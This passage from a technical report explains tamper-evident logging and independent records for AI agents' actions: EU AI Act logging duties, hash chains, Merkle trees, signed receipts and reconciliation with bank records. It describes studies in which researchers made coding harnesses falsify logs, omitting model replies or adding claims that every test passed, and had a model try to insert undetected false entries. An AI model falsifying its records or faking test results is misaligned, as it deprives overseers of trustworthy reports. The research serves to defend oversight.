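The entry still lacks the account and the amount, the gap Zhao pointed out. OWASP's guidance on agents does ask operators to log such arguments, and Zhao proposes adding them to the IETF minimum.

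The draft also does not specify the format of an entry. An individual proposal, the IETF's *WIMSE Authorization Evidence* (2026), would fill this gap with a signed record of each authorization decision. An earlier version, Munoz's *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (2026), ties the record to the exact bytes of the request sent after authorization. As with the payment digest, an investigator would also need a copy of the request to read the amount.

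A fuller entry also separates what the agent asked for from what happened. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a prototype logging system whose entries have eight parts:

- the action the model proposed, with its arguments
- the rules that checked it, their verdicts and the policy version
- any human approval, including the text the approver saw
- the command or request that actually ran
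- its effect, such as a return value or an error
- the sources the agent had used, and whether it was working in a test or production environment
- the versions of the agent's software and tools
- the agent that delegated the task, if there was one

These parts would let an investigator tell an error in the model's output from a change the harness made afterwards. The entries leave out the model's reasoning because it varies between models and versions, it may be confidential, and a provider's contract may forbid logging it. Omitting it is acceptable because an agent's explanation is weak evidence of what it did.

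Named fields also make entries easier to find. The researchers planted a prompt injection in a synthetic log and looked for the check that had evaluated the harmful action. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, one of them correct, while a lookup by field returned only that match. They concede that part of the gain comes from the search tool.

Permissions can change during a task, so an entry also needs to record the permissions in force at that moment. *Agent Auditing Architecture*, a draft for the IETF (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), therefore treats authorization as a state that changes over time. If the clerk's permission ended at 10:05, a log showing only the 10:00 approval would make the payment at 10:10 look proper.

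### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Companies that sell or use high-risk AI systems in the EU will have legal duties to keep logs. The text of the act is available as the European Commission's *Article 12*, activeMind.legal's *Article 19* and the European Commission's *Article 26*:

| Article | Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name |
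| 19 | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months | The provider |
| 26 | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months | The deployer, which uses the system |

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs that help people detect risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and monitor its operation. It sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It has no explicit rule on whether an agent that emails job applicants must log the recipient of each message.

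The six months is a minimum, since the period must also suit the system's purpose. It would often be too short for payments, because national accounting laws generally require companies to keep payment records for years. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

Like the oversight duties in Article 14, these duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union amended the act and postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to two later dates:

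- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I

The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

Some systems will remain outside the duties even after those dates. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model until it significantly changes the design. An agent on sale in November 2027 could be exempt from the logging requirement for a while, although frequent redesigns would shorten the exemption. For Annex I products, the Commission can limit requirements, including those in Articles 12 and 19, where a product law already gives equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

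An agent that only pays suppliers probably isn't high-risk at all, so its operator has to decide what to log for other reasons.

The European Union attributes the delay partly to late technical standards, two of which concern logging. According to Zhao, the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, has been a final draft at stage 50.20 since 28 August 2026, and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was "Under Approval" on 29 September 2026. On those dates, neither was a finished standard that a buyer could require in a contract.

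### Detail and privacy

The details that make a log useful can also make it intrusive. Entries about invoices may contain names, bank accounts and parts of emails, and over several months they show when the clerk works and how often the manager refuses a request. The 2026 amendment restates that EU data-protection law applies to personal data processed under the AI Act. Data-protection law can override the six-month minimum for keeping logs. *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, from datenschutz notizen, treats the six months as a baseline for planning retention.

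Zhao recommends recording only the fields needed to settle a claim, and limiting access and retention. For the invoice, the gateway needs the supplier's account and a digest of the invoice file, but not the whole mailbox search that led to the payment.

Bindschaedler and colleagues reduce the exposure of sensitive details by splitting each entry. The log that auditors check for changes holds digests and basic facts such as the tool's name and the time. The sensitive details are in a separate encrypted store, where every event has its own key. An auditor who investigates three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can't read the details of the other 997.

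The operator calculates each event's key from a key for the whole batch, and the batch key from a single master secret. Anyone who obtained the batch key through a court order could therefore read every event in the batch. Deleting one event's key doesn't erase the event, because the operator can calculate the key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that erasing an event requires destroying or replacing the batch key, but under their formula anyone with the master secret could recalculate that key too. Random batch keys would avoid this problem. The researchers don't claim that destroying keys satisfies the EU's data-protection law, and the unencrypted facts would still be in the record.

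A company could divide access to the accounts agent's log as follows:

| Who | Reading | Deleting |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and harness | None | None |
| Gateway and authorization server | Their own entries | None |
| Storage administrators | Encrypted data only | Entries past their retention date |
| Auditor or investigator | Entries that concern the case | None |
| Data protection officer, together with a second person | Entries that concern a request | Early deletion, which creates a new entry |

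The agent has no access to old logs because they can contain tokens or personal data that it doesn't need. Anyone who might have to answer for a payment should also be unable to delete the log entries about it. If a dispute is pending, the company should suspend scheduled deletion of the entries involved.

### A chain of four entries

Access rules don't protect the log from an administrator who ignores them or an intruder who gets around them. A hash chain can expose the resulting changes. Each entry includes the digest of the entry before it, so every digest depends on all earlier entries:

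d(i) = H(content(i) ‖ d(i−1))

Here H is the formula that computes a digest, ‖ means that the two pieces of data are joined, and d(0) is a fixed starting value. For the invoice, the chain could look like this, with invented and shortened digests:

| Entry | Content | Digest of the previous entry | Its own digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:55 Gateway stores a payment of 18,400 euros to the account ending 4471 | 0000 | 5e21 |
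| 2 | 10:00 Manager approves the payment | 5e21 | a90c |
| 3 | 10:10 Gateway sends the payment | a90c | 17f4 |
| 4 | 10:11 Bank confirms the payment | 17f4 | d3b8 |

Suppose the account turns out to belong to a fraudster, and somebody changes entry 2 to name the clerk as the approver. The digest of entry 2 is now 60b2, but entry 3 still contains the old digest, a90c. An auditor who recomputes the digests will find this mismatch. It shows where to look but not what entry 2 originally contained, so the company also needs a copy of the original record.

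A more careful culprit would also write 60b2 into entry 3. That changes the digest of entry 3, so entry 4 needs correcting too. Once that is done, all the links match again and the final digest is 0c47. Rewriting a long log this way is quick. The prototype took about 48 microseconds to record an event with a chain, so at that speed somebody could rebuild a million entries in 48 seconds.

### Checkpoints held by another party

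The only remaining sign of the rewrite is that the chain's final digest has changed, which a checkpoint can reveal. Suppose the gateway sent the company's outside auditor a short note at 10:15 that the log had four entries and ended in d3b8. If the company later presents a chain that ends in 0c47, the auditor can see that somebody has rewritten it. The note includes the number of entries because deleting entry 4 would leave three entries that still form a valid chain.

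The company can also send checkpoints to its bank or another business partner. The holder needs only about 32 bytes for each digest and doesn't have to see any payments. But investigators must get the checkpoint from that holder, because anyone who altered the log could also have altered a copy on the company's own server.

Entries can be changed without detection until the next checkpoint leaves the company. If the agent makes 20 calls a minute and the gateway sends a checkpoint after every 100 entries, an entry is exposed for up to five minutes. Sending checkpoints on a fixed schedule is safer in quiet periods, when 100 entries might take a week to accumulate. An operator could also delay a checkpoint to gain time to alter entries, so the holder should report any checkpoints that don't arrive on time.

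### Signatures and custody of the key

A digital signature also identifies the writer of an entry. The gateway signs each entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If somebody changes the account number in a signed entry, the check fails.

This protection depends on who can use the private key. If the key is in the harness's settings, whoever controls the harness can alter an entry and sign it again. The operator can instead place the key in a separate signing service or a hardware module that signs data without releasing the key. This prevents theft, but an intruder on the gateway could still get false entries signed. The service can limit the damage by numbering every entry and never signing the same number twice. An intruder could then add false entries but couldn't replace one that was already signed.

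The auditor also needs a reliable copy of the public key. If the company supplies both the log and the key on the day of the investigation, it could have created a new pair of keys and signed a new log the night before.

### Forward integrity

An intruder who takes over the gateway may obtain the current signing key. The cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed a way to protect the entries written before the break-in, a property they called forward integrity. The gateway uses a new secret key for each entry and destroys the old one:

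tag(i) = MAC(k(i), entry(i))

k(i+1) = H(k(i))

A message authentication code (MAC) is a digest that nobody can compute without the key. The auditor keeps the first key, k(1), and can compute all the others from it. The gateway keeps only the current key.

Suppose the intruder arrives after entry 3 and finds k(4). The intruder can compute k(5) and all later keys and forge entries from that point on. But H can't be run backwards, so the intruder can't compute k(2) and can't make a valid tag for a changed entry 2. The intruder could still delete the last entries, making it look as if nothing more had happened. Regular entries, such as one every minute, would show that the log had ended early.

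Forward integrity offers little protection against a dishonest operator. An operator who secretly keeps k(1) can rewrite the whole log with valid tags. The auditor could do the same, because the key used to check tags can also forge them. A company that expects to defend its log when its own conduct is under suspicion therefore needs checkpoints as well.

### Merkle trees

To verify that an early entry in a simple chain leads to the checkpoint, the auditor needs every later entry. Entries in the prototype are 512 bytes each, so with a log of a million entries, the auditor could need about 500 megabytes of data on payments unrelated to the case.

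A Merkle tree avoids this by combining digests in pairs. For the four invoice entries, let a1 to a4 be the digests of the individual entries. The tree first combines a1 with a2 and a3 with a4, and then combines the two results into one root:

root = H( H(a1 ‖ a2) ‖ H(a3 ‖ a4) )

The root serves as the checkpoint. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the company gives the auditor the entry, a4 and H(a1 ‖ a2). The auditor computes a3 from the entry, combines it with a4, and combines the result with H(a1 ‖ a2). If the final result equals the root, entry 3 was in the log when the company sent that checkpoint. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the other entries beyond the two digests.

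Each doubling of the log adds only one digest to this inclusion proof. A tree with 20 levels holds 2^20, or 1,048,576, entries. A proof for any one of them takes 20 digests of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach used such trees for growing logs in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). Their design also allows a short proof that Friday's log contains Thursday's log unchanged, with any new entries added at the end. Whoever holds the checkpoints can verify this every day without reading any entries.

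### Public logs with witnesses

A company could still keep two versions of its log and send checkpoints from one to the auditor and from the other to the bank. Each version would be internally consistent, so neither the auditor nor the bank would notice unless they compared their checkpoints.

Public transparency logs can make that comparison routine. The best-known example, Certificate Transparency, records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. An agent's operator could publish only the roots of its log and keep the entries private.

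Witnesses make it harder to maintain two versions of the log. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last root it saw and signs a new one only after receiving proof that the new log extends the old one. Suppose the auditor accepts a root only if two of three witnesses have signed it. Any two such pairs share at least one witness, so the company would need a witness willing to sign two conflicting histories.

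Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose using SCITT, an existing design for such services, in audits of agents, so that nobody can later deny that a record existed. A timestamping authority is a simpler alternative. It signs a digest together with the time, which shows that the data existed by then, but it doesn't check whether the company has also had a conflicting digest signed.

### Write-once storage

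Checkpoints and trees expose a deletion, but they can't restore the entry. Write-once storage prevents the loss by blocking overwrites and deletions until a set date.

The storage should be in a separate account with its own administrators. Otherwise an intruder with the gateway's administrator password could shorten the retention period or close the account. PocketOS's volume backups had no such separation from its database.

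Write-once storage can conflict with privacy because nobody can delete personal data logged by mistake before the retention period ends. If the company encrypts the details before storing them and keeps the keys elsewhere, it can make the details unreadable by deleting the keys. It should test that it can still decrypt old entries, since losing the keys by accident would also make them unreadable.

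### The Agent Flight Recorder tests

Bindschaedler and colleagues build a Merkle tree for each batch of events and link its root to the previous batch's root in a hash chain. They publish the result on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The published data contains no event content.

The researchers added one layer at a time and recorded 10,000 synthetic agent actions with each version, repeating the test 30 times on one computer:

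| Version | Median time per event | Slowest 1% took at least | Storage per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 microseconds | 0.03 milliseconds | 272 bytes |
| With named fields | 6.0 microseconds | 0.01 milliseconds | 476 bytes |
| With a hash chain | 48.2 microseconds | 0.08 milliseconds | 477 bytes |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 microseconds | 4.1 milliseconds | 512 bytes |
| With the blockchain | 47.6 microseconds | 30 milliseconds | 512 bytes |

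The full system takes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. The paper describes these totals as the amount added, but the increase over the plain log is about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Preparing a transaction at the end of a batch adds an occasional 30 milliseconds, though a company could do this in the background. None of this would noticeably delay a payment. For 10,000 actions a day, the log would grow by about 5 megabytes, or more if the entries contain long documents. A check on real coding sessions showed a similar pattern, but it covered only 38 events.

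The researchers also tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions and counted how often each version exposed the change. A plain log exposed nothing, with or without named fields. The other versions did better:

| Change | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With the blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
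| Writing a second, conflicting history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The hash chain missed changes to the last event because no later entry contained its digest. The Merkle version detected them by comparing the event with the digest stored when the system closed the batch. This works only if whoever changed the event did not also change the stored digest.

The last row is closest to the rewritten invoice log, since each history has valid links. The researchers detected nothing with the chain or the tree until they compared the roots with an outside copy. These results follow from the mathematics and show mainly that the software works as designed. They are weak evidence of how often a company would catch a real culprit, because that person would choose the method least likely to leave a trace.

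### Whether the blockchain adds anything

Publishing the roots is cheap on some networks and expensive on others. The researchers measured the computing work of 100 transactions on a test network and projected the fees for 100,000 events, with one root for every 100:

- about $2.30 on a secondary network that settles its records on Ethereum
- $6,885 on Ethereum itself

Both figures assume an Ether price of $2,500 and will change with fees.

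The researchers didn't test a version in which another party, rather than a blockchain, held the checkpoints, so their results don't show that the blockchain detects anything that version would miss. In the test with conflicting histories, the system compared two roots, and it would have found the same difference if an auditor had kept the original root.

The researchers argue that a public blockchain is useful when two companies have not chosen an auditor or a log that both trust. If one company's agent asks the other's to place an order, and the companies later disagree about who authorized it, the blockchain gives them a record that neither controls. The researchers accept that a hash chain and write-once storage are enough for a company's internal audits, and that two parties who have agreed on an auditor may do better with a transparency log or a timestamping authority.

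Even strangers must know in advance which blockchain account belongs to the recorder. Otherwise, a company could publish two histories from two accounts and later choose which one to present. Somebody must also keep the entries and proofs, because the blockchain holds only digests. For the company with the 18,400-euro invoice, regular checkpoints with its auditor or bank would serve the same purpose and be simpler to run.

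### False and missing entries

All these methods protect an entry only after it has been written. If the harness records that the manager approved a payment she never saw, the false entry still gets a valid digest, a valid signature and a place in the Merkle tree. Falsified logs also passed the hash-chain check in the experiment by Dai and colleagues. Bindschaedler and colleagues offer no guarantee about entries that an intruder writes after taking full control of the computer.

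A missing entry is just as hard to detect. If the agent sends a payment to the bank without going through the gateway, the gateway doesn't record it. The remaining entries still form an unbroken chain that matches the auditor's checkpoint. Zhao gives a formal argument that no check of the agent's own records can rule out such an omission.

Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway in protected hardware that can prove which software is running. An outsider could then verify that nobody had replaced the recording program with one that skips certain payments. They haven't built this. Even with this hardware, a payment made with a key that works without the gateway would leave no entry in its log.

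## Records written by someone other than the agent

A payment that bypasses the gateway is missing from the gateway's log, but the bank still has an entry for it. The bank is a second writer, meaning a party other than the agent and its harness that keeps its own record of the same actions. A company can find the payment by comparing the two records.

### Independence from the model, the harness and the operator

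How much a second record is worth in a dispute depends on who could have influenced it.

- A record is independent of the model if the model can't write or change entries. Harness logs usually meet this test because ordinary code writes them, but an agent with a tool that runs commands may be able to edit the log file.
- A record is independent of the harness if a separate program writes down what it observes itself. A program that only copies the harness's log repeats the harness's errors.
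- A record is independent of the operator if another organisation writes and keeps it.

The company's gateway log is independent of the model and the harness, which is enough to investigate a software fault. It is weaker evidence if the supplier accuses the company of lying, because a company administrator might control both logs. The bank's record is also independent of the company.

Two programs aren't independent if they share a login. In the first experiments by Dai and colleagues, the harness's database login would have let it add entries in the second writer's name. None of the harnesses did so, and later runs used separate logins. Common ownership can also weaken independence. Anthropic makes both the Claude Code harness and the model behind it, so its stored copies of the model's output are independent of the operator but not of the harness's maker.

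### Six places to record an action

| Place | What it sees | What it misses | Who could alter or suppress entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the harness | Model output, tool calls and their results | Anything the harness drops or misreports | The harness, the operator, sometimes the agent |
| Proxy beside the harness | Messages that pass through it, for example to and from the model | Messages that take another route; what happens at the bank | The operator |
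| Gateway | Requests with their arguments, including those it refuses | Calls made with a key that works without the gateway | The operator |
| Authorization server | Approvals, and tokens issued or revoked | What the agent did with a token | Whoever runs the server |
| Model provider | What the model received and returned | Whether the harness ran a tool call, and with what result | The provider |
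| Receiving service | Requests that reached it and what it did with them | The clerk's request, the model's output, calls to other services | The service |

A proxy passes messages between two programs and can keep a copy. *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) places a similar wrapper between the agent and its tools. For every call, a separate signing service signs a record of the tool's name, the time, and digests of the input and output. The operator runs that service, so the signature does not protect against a dishonest operator.

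A gateway is the best place to record refusals, since a refused payment never reaches the bank and the bank has no record of it. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026), a specification for such gateways, requires signed receipts for actions the gateway denies or postpones as well as those it allows.

Recording at a gateway adds little delay. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Aegis, a gateway that checks each tool call and writes a signed entry. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. The entries recorded which program made the call but not everyone who had passed the task along. If one agent hands the invoice to another, the log may record only the agent that requested the payment.

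The order of recording and acting also matters. If the gateway sends a payment and crashes before writing the entry, the payment is missing from its log. *Airlock* (2026), a sandbox design, avoids this for network connections by opening each new HTTPS connection only after securing the entry in a remote log, because nobody can undo a connection. File accesses don't wait for the log. The connection entries could show that the agent contacted the bank, but not how much it paid.

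The authorization server's log is useful mainly as a record of approvals. If a token is valid for an hour and covers any payment, the log looks the same whether the agent made one payment or fifty. The model provider's record can show that the model requested a payment to the account ending 4471. That would expose a harness that changed the account afterwards, but the record can't show whether the bank paid.

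No record made in a single place covers the whole route from the clerk to the bank. Nian and colleagues add that when several companies are involved, there may be no party with the full trail. An investigator then has to combine several records.

### What agent frameworks record today

Dai and colleagues searched the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. They left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code. A language model read each framework and had to quote the lines behind its verdict. It found no framework that passed. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept a log that only the framework wrote, one of them with a checksum that the framework also computed. A model from a second vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found that none passed. People rechecked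 some of the audit's other findings but not this one.

The researchers then tested what a hash chain would add. They had the coding agent aider keep a hash chain over its own log and made it falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a paragraph in which the model appeared to report that every test had passed. All 28 chains verified, because aider had computed them over the false logs.

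Records can also be incomplete when no one has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends several at once, SWE-agent refuses the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the refusal. In 28 unmodified runs with GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9%) were missing from the records, across 19 of the runs. SWE-agent had refused 21 of the missing calls because the model sent more than one at once, and 14 because of an argument it didn't accept. The researchers couldn't explain the other two.

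The refused calls never ran, so these gaps hid only attempts. An investigator might still need to know about those attempts, because a model that tries to pay the same invoice three times in one turn has a problem even if the harness stops it. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

### Readers and altered records

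A company without a second record might ask an expert or a language model to check the log for signs of tampering. To test this, Dai and colleagues ran five coding harnesses (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent) on fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks recreated failures from real production incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a common set of coding problems. Each harness used Claude Sonnet 5 and attempted every task twice, for at most seven minutes each time, for a total of 140 runs.

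They took 115 records from these runs and made one changed copy of each by removing an entry, rewriting one or adding something that never happened. Readers received one record at a time, without the other version, and had to decide whether somebody had altered it.

| Reader | Altered records reported | Unaltered records wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
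| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini had a high detection rate, but it also reported two in five honest records. The people were volunteers the researchers knew, and professional auditors might do better. The researchers had also refined their script until Sonnet 5, shown both copies side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time, so a cruder forgery might be easier to spot.

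Omissions were especially hard to notice. In a separate experiment with the falsified aider logs, the researchers asked Sonnet 5 directly whether each record was faithful. It rejected 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply, but also 5 of the 13 faithful ones. It rejected all 14 logs with the added paragraph, probably because they contained no output from the tests that the paragraph mentioned.

The models were much better at finding the code fault that a run had dealt with. They named it in 74% to 91% of runs when they had the record, and in 17% or fewer when they had only the final code. However, they overestimated how many of the passages they quoted rested on more than the agent's own words. They put the share at 87% to 96%, while a fixed rule that identified the author of each passage put it at 41% to 69%. A company that asks a model to summarise a disputed run may therefore get a correct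 diagnosis with a misleading account of how well the evidence supports it.

### Reconciliation

Comparing two records entry by entry is called reconciliation, and accountants have long done it with a company's books and its bank statement. For the agent's payments, it could work like this:

1. Take the harness's log and the bank's record for the same period, allowing for delays such as a Friday payment that the bank enters on Monday.
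2. Reduce each entry to the fields that both records contain, such as the account, amount and reference number.
3. For every payment in the bank's record, look for the same payment in the harness's log. A payment without a match is an omission from the log.
4. For every payment in the harness's log, look for a match at the bank. An entry without one may be a fabrication, a changed entry or a payment that never reached the bank.
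5. Use each entry as a match only once. Otherwise one real payment could confirm two entries in the log.
6. Set aside leftovers that have a known harmless cause, using rules written before anyone has seen the records.

Suppose the records for one day look like this:

| Harness's log | Bank's record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 400 euros to the cleaning firm | 400 euros to the cleaning firm | Match |
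| No entry | 2,000 euros to an unknown account | Omission |
| 950 euros to the courier | No entry | Fabrication, or a payment that failed |
| 18,400 euros to the account ending 4471 | 18,400 euros to the account ending 8820 | Changed entry, with a leftover on each side |

Both searches are necessary, because looking up each log entry in the bank's records would miss the 2,000 euros, and looking up each bank payment in the log would miss the courier's 950 euros. An unmatched entry shows where the records disagree, but people still have to find out why. The courier's payment may have failed because of a mistyped account number, in which case the harness recorded a failed attempt as a success.

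### The second writer in the Hearsay study

Dai and colleagues built such a second record for their coding agents and called it a ledger. A program outside the harness logged every message between the harness and the model. It also logged the processes that the agent started and the files that changed. The researchers then compared the harness's record with the ledger in both directions, using short rules for each log format:

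| Test | False or altered records reported | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| aider logs falsified during the run | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Changed copies from the Sonnet 5 runs, with the originals available | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| New records from DeepSeek V4 Pro runs, read one at a time | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5 runs on three harnesses, with rules fixed before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
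| GPT-5.5 runs on the other two harnesses, added later under the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The test in which the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations is the most informative because the researchers couldn't adjust their rules to the results. The comparison found all 19 fabrications, 16 of 17 rewritten entries and 29 of 30 omissions. It also reported missing entries in 15 of the 84 unaltered records. These reports were correct, because SWE-agent had dropped those tool calls.

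The false-alarm figure for the DeepSeek runs is less reliable because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after reading those records. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the comparison flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. Most of these false alarms occurred because the output of a run's last tool call never goes back to the model, so the log of model messages can't confirm it. An operator who introduces reconciliation should expect to spend time sorting out similar false alarms, and should test the finished rules on new records.

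The researchers checked that the comparison had not passed the honest records because it never flags anything. They compared 199 unaltered records with the ledger of a different run, and the rules flagged all of them.

They also gave a language model the rules and asked it to insert false entries that would escape notice. None of its 65 attempts with new text succeeded. All 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence did, because the original rules allowed one ledger entry to confirm several entries in the record. With a stricter rule, all 50 attempts in a second round failed, but the rule also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from cline.

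The ledger had little overhead. The proxy added about 1.2 milliseconds per call. In the GPT-5.5 runs on three harnesses, the ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, mostly because two harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the researchers kept each version. The necessary content took up only 1.08 times as much space as those records.

### False information at the source

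A log of model messages can't expose a false entry in the harness's log if the harness sent the model the same false information. Suppose the bank refuses the payment of 18,400 euros, but the harness sends the model a confirmation and records the payment as successful in its log. The proxy and the model provider will both have the false confirmation, which matches the harness's log, so only the bank's record will show the refusal.

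Dai and colleagues tested such a case by changing the output of failing software tests to a pass before the model or the log received it. The messages in the ledger contained the false result, but the ledger also held each program's exit code, a number that shows whether the program succeeded. The exit codes exposed the false result in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, and there were no false alarms in 14 normal runs. The exit code doesn't show what a program printed, so a change to the details of a successful result could still go unnoticed.

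An operator could also rewrite the ledger, so the researchers retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls from the GPT-5.5 runs on three harnesses. Every copy was identical to the ledger's. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, and those all matched. The researchers fetched the 708 copies within 24 hours, so the test doesn't show whether a company could still get them months later, when a supplier complains.

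The study covered short coding tasks run by one operator, and scripts made most of the alterations. Records from an agent that works for weeks across several companies would be harder to match. The study also assumed that the harness could reach the model only through the proxy. The researchers enforced this in the GPT-5.5 runs by blocking every other network route.

Giving readers the ledger along with the record barely changed how often they named the fault. The researchers didn't test whether the ledger helped readers spot alterations. For that, the researchers relied on the fixed rules, which don't depend on a reader's judgement about which passages to trust.

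### Receipts from the receiving service

The bank's record is independent of the company, but an auditor may receive it as a file that the company downloaded and could have edited. A signed receipt solves this problem. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes Sello, a protocol in which the service that receives an agent's call signs a receipt and publishes it encrypted. The agent's owner, for whom the agent works, can later find and read the receipt. Figuera distinguishes the owner from the firm that runs the agent, and the owner may not trust that firm. In the invoice example, the company fills both roles.

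1. The company creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one. The authorization server includes the public one in the agent's token and signs the token.
2. The agent presents the token to the bank, which checks it and makes or refuses the payment.
3. The bank writes a receipt with an identifier for the agent, the type of action, the outcome, the time, and digests of the request and the response.
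4. The bank encrypts the receipt with the company's public key and signs the result with its own private key.
5. The bank sends the signed receipt to a public transparency log that the token names. A digest of the token remains unencrypted.
6. The company computes the same digest from its copy of the token and searches the log for it. It checks that the log really contains the receipt, verifies the bank's signature and decrypts the contents.

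The encryption key is inside the signed token so that the agent can't replace it. If the agent could supply a different key, the bank would encrypt the receipt for somebody else and the company couldn't read it.

A standard receipt contains only the digest, so the company needs its own copy of the request to read the amount. The format lets services add their own fields, so a bank could include the amount and account.

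Sello's first version lists the public keys of all services in a file that a central organisation signs, which Figuera regards as a stopgap. If a thief steals the bank's signing key, the file lists when the key became invalid. The owner compares that time with when the log received the receipt, because a thief could write any date into the receipt itself. Forged receipts that entered the log before the bank noticed the theft would still pass.

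Several other projects issue signed receipts for agents' actions, but in most, the signer is the agent's platform, a proxy or a gateway on the operator's side. Signet is closer to Sello. Figuera describes the tool server as signing responses with its own key, although his comparison table lists Signet as lacking signatures by the receiver. Sello differs more clearly in its encryption to the owner and its public log.

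### Measurements and weaknesses of Sello

A Sello receipt takes up 467 bytes, however large the request was. On a laptop, creating one took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one took 0.28. At that speed, an owner could check 100,000 receipts in about half a minute. These figures come from Figuera's own software, running with a simulated log on the same laptop. He didn't measure how long a real public log takes to accept a receipt. The bank could send the receipt to the log in the background after answering the agent, but a crash at that moment might leave a payment without a receipt.

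Receipts exist only for calls that reach a participating service. If the agent deletes files on the company's own computer, or pays through a bank that doesn't use Sello, the public log stays empty, just as it would if the agent had done nothing. Figuera suggests that selected services could send regular receipts even when no calls arrive, so that a gap would be noticeable, but he hasn't built this and admits that the operator could block those messages too.

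The owner also has to know which token to search for, so a company whose tokens last five minutes has to keep the digest of every token it issues. An old key like the one PocketOS's agent found would carry no encryption key for the owner, so a service couldn't produce a Sello receipt when an agent used that key.

The public log may leave receipts out of its answer. If it holds twenty receipts for a token and returns only ten, those ten will still pass every check. The company can download the whole log and search it, or ask services to send each receipt to several independent logs. A log could also sign a statement that its answer is complete, which would give the company evidence that the statement was false if another receipt turned up later. Sello's first version includes none of these safeguards.

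A dishonest bank could collude with the operator to sign a false receipt. Receipts from other services can make this harder. If the agent supposedly ordered and paid for boxes, the supplier's ordering system should also have issued a receipt. But Figuera offers this as an extra safeguard, not a guarantee, and some actions involve only one service.

Encryption protects the contents of a receipt, but observers can still see which service signed it and how many receipts belong to one token. If the company loses its private key, it can no longer read any of its receipts.

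When the company is both owner and operator, it holds the decryption key, so it could also refuse to open an embarrassing receipt for an outside auditor. Figuera proposes encrypting receipts for a regulator too, so that the regulator could read them without the company's help, but he hasn't built this extension either.

### Why services have little reason to take part

This approach depends on banks, email providers and other services choosing to issue receipts. In his draft of May 2026, Figuera says Sello has no adoption and sees no law, commercial pressure or user demand that would change this. A service would have to manage signing keys and handle failed submissions, while most of the benefit would go to the agent's owner. A signed receipt could also become evidence against the service if it had made a mistake.

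He names three possible incentives: a law could require receipts, payment systems could settle only transactions that have them, or customers could pay more for services that provide them. The EU AI Act's logging duties don't extend to every bank or website that an agent contacts. Tying receipts to payments seems more plausible for invoices, because banks and merchants already exchange confirmations and share an interest in settling disputes.

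For now, companies can reconcile their agents' logs with records that services already keep, such as bank statements and a mail server's list of sent messages. These records have no special signature for agents, so an auditor should get them directly from the service. The company should retrieve its own copies through a login that the agent and its harness can't use. Otherwise the harness could edit the company's copy of a bank statement before anyone compared it with the log.

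## Testing a claim about an agent against the records

Reconciliation gives a company a list of matched and unmatched items. A customer or an auditor usually asks whether a broader claim is true, such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao uses this example, from an imaginary firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them, to explain what an auditor needs before testing a claim.

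Nobody can test the statement because it doesn't define approval. Suppose an employee clicks a confirmation button in the agent's chat window. One auditor might accept the click as approval, while another might insist on a grant from the authorization server, so they could reach opposite conclusions from the same logs. The statement also doesn't specify which months it covers, whether one approval can cover ten emails, or which records would prove it wrong.

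### Making the claim checkable

Zhao calls a claim auditable if it specifies four elements before anyone reaches a verdict. For the firm's emails, they are:

| Element | Email claim |
|---|---|
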